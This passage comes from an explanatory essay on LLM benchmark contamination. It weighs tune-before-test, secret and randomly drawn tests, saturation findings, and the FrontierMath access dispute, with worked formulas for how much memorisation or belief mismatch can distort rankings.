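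m > (s₁ − s₂) / (1 − s₂)

Suppose the two models solve 80% and 70% of the items as released, and 90% and 88% after equal training. Before the training, the weaker model would have to memorise more than a third of the test to take the lead, or 167 items out of 500. Afterwards, it would have to memorise just over a sixth, or 84 items. Equal training reduces the number needed whenever it brings the ratio of the models' error rates closer to 1. Here the error rates go from 20% and 30% to 10% and 12%.

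The tuning might also make the model forget some of what it had memorised, but 3,000 steps of short examples are probably too few to erase much. The rule could make contamination more tempting. If every model gets the same practice, legitimate preparation does less to raise a developer's rank, while leaked test items help as much as before.

### What the rule asks of evaluators and developers

Chen and colleagues call tune-before-test useful but imperfect. Their game leaves out noise in the scores, developers' uncertainty about their rivals and differences in budgets. Noise could change the result, because a little extra effort would then only improve the odds of a higher rank, and the reward would rise smoothly instead of in jumps. Developers might then settle at a stable but positive level of effort, as in the contamination game. Chen and colleagues also accept that the rule may blur the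 difference between how capable a model is and how well it adapts to new training. A developer could exploit this by building a model that responds well to the evaluator's published tuning procedure.

The rule makes evaluation more expensive, since the evaluator has to train every model for every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues reply that a leaderboard would need fewer benchmarks if all of them ranked models similarly. In an earlier version of their study, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommended making the rule a default part of benchmarking. In the 2026 version, they describe it as a complement to testing models as released. This is more defensible, because a company that wants to use a model without further training needs to know how well it already works.

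Many recent benchmarks come without training data, so evaluators have nothing to tune models on. Zhang and colleagues ask benchmark designers to supply it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version of the rule that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set. This version made model rankings on GSM8K and two other mathematics benchmarks more consistent, about as much as ordinary tuning did. However, these benchmarks consist of short problems with definite answers, and it would be much harder to standardise practice for repairing software or working as an agent for hours.

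Closed models are a bigger obstacle because some companies do not readily let outsiders fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues put the responsibility on the companies and argue that the rule would give them a reason to allow fine-tuning. That would work only if companies wanted a place on such a leaderboard enough to do so. A company that already ranks highly on ordinary leaderboards has little reason to submit its model to a test that might remove its lead.

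### Secret and random tests

An evaluator can also discourage preparation by not telling developers what the test will contain. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot always achieve the best result for society if it leaves out some of the tasks that matter, because the developer has no reason to work on tasks it knows won't count. They also consider tests that the evaluator draws at random and keeps secret. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws a single task, and the developer does best by maximising its expected score over all the tasks it thinks might come up.

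The result is only as good as the developer's guess. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. μ gives each task's real importance, and π gives the developer's belief about how likely it is to be tested. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. If programming, medicine and law have real weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the developer believes the test will weight them at 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is 0.1. If B is 40 points, the loss is then at most 16 points of average score. This is a loose upper limit, but it shows that secrecy helps most when developers expect the test to reflect what users need.

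A ranking based on one random task would be mostly luck. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a pool of F, and a model's scores on the tasks have a variance of σ², the variance of its average score is

(σ² / k) × (F − k) / (F − 1)

If a pool has 100 tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the standard error is 15 points when one task is drawn and 2.6 when 25 are drawn. Drawing more tasks makes the ranking more reliable but reveals the pool sooner.

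Unlike tune-before-test, secret tests prevent developers from memorising the questions, because developers never see them. They also work with closed models and need no training data. Dated problems offer similar protection while they are new. But a developer can still train on the task that a secret test measures, since it can usually guess the subject and format of a well-known private test.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that private benchmarks become saturated as fast as public ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. The finding suggests that real progress and training on the test task contribute more to saturation than leaked questions do. However, many private tests may also leak, for example when evaluators send the questions to a company's online service. Even if both kinds of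 benchmark saturate equally fast, a private one can give accurate scores until then, when a public one's scores may be inflated.

Keeping a test secret also raises the question of who has access to it. Branford and Kraft discuss FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. OpenAI paid for the work and cited FrontierMath results when it announced its o3 model in December 2024. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3 came out, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

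Branford and Kraft say that such behaviour invalidates the idea of AI evaluation, but they do not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. The score may have been honest, but readers of the announcement did not know they were relying on a promise. Letting only one developer see a test is also worse in one respect than publishing it, because publication gives every developer the same opportunity to prepare. OpenAI could have benefited without training on the problems, since even using them to choose between versions of a model could have raised its score.

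An evaluator could combine secrecy with tune-before-test by publishing practice questions, keeping the test questions secret and giving every model the same training on the practice set. Equal training would reduce the advantage of having practised, and secrecy would prevent memorisation. This would restore much of the ImageNet challenge's setup, in which the organisers supplied the training data and scored entries themselves. It would be easiest for models with downloadable weights, which an evaluator can tune and test on its own computers. A company that keeps its weights private would have to run the tuning and the test on its own service, so it would receive the secret questions the first time anyone used them.
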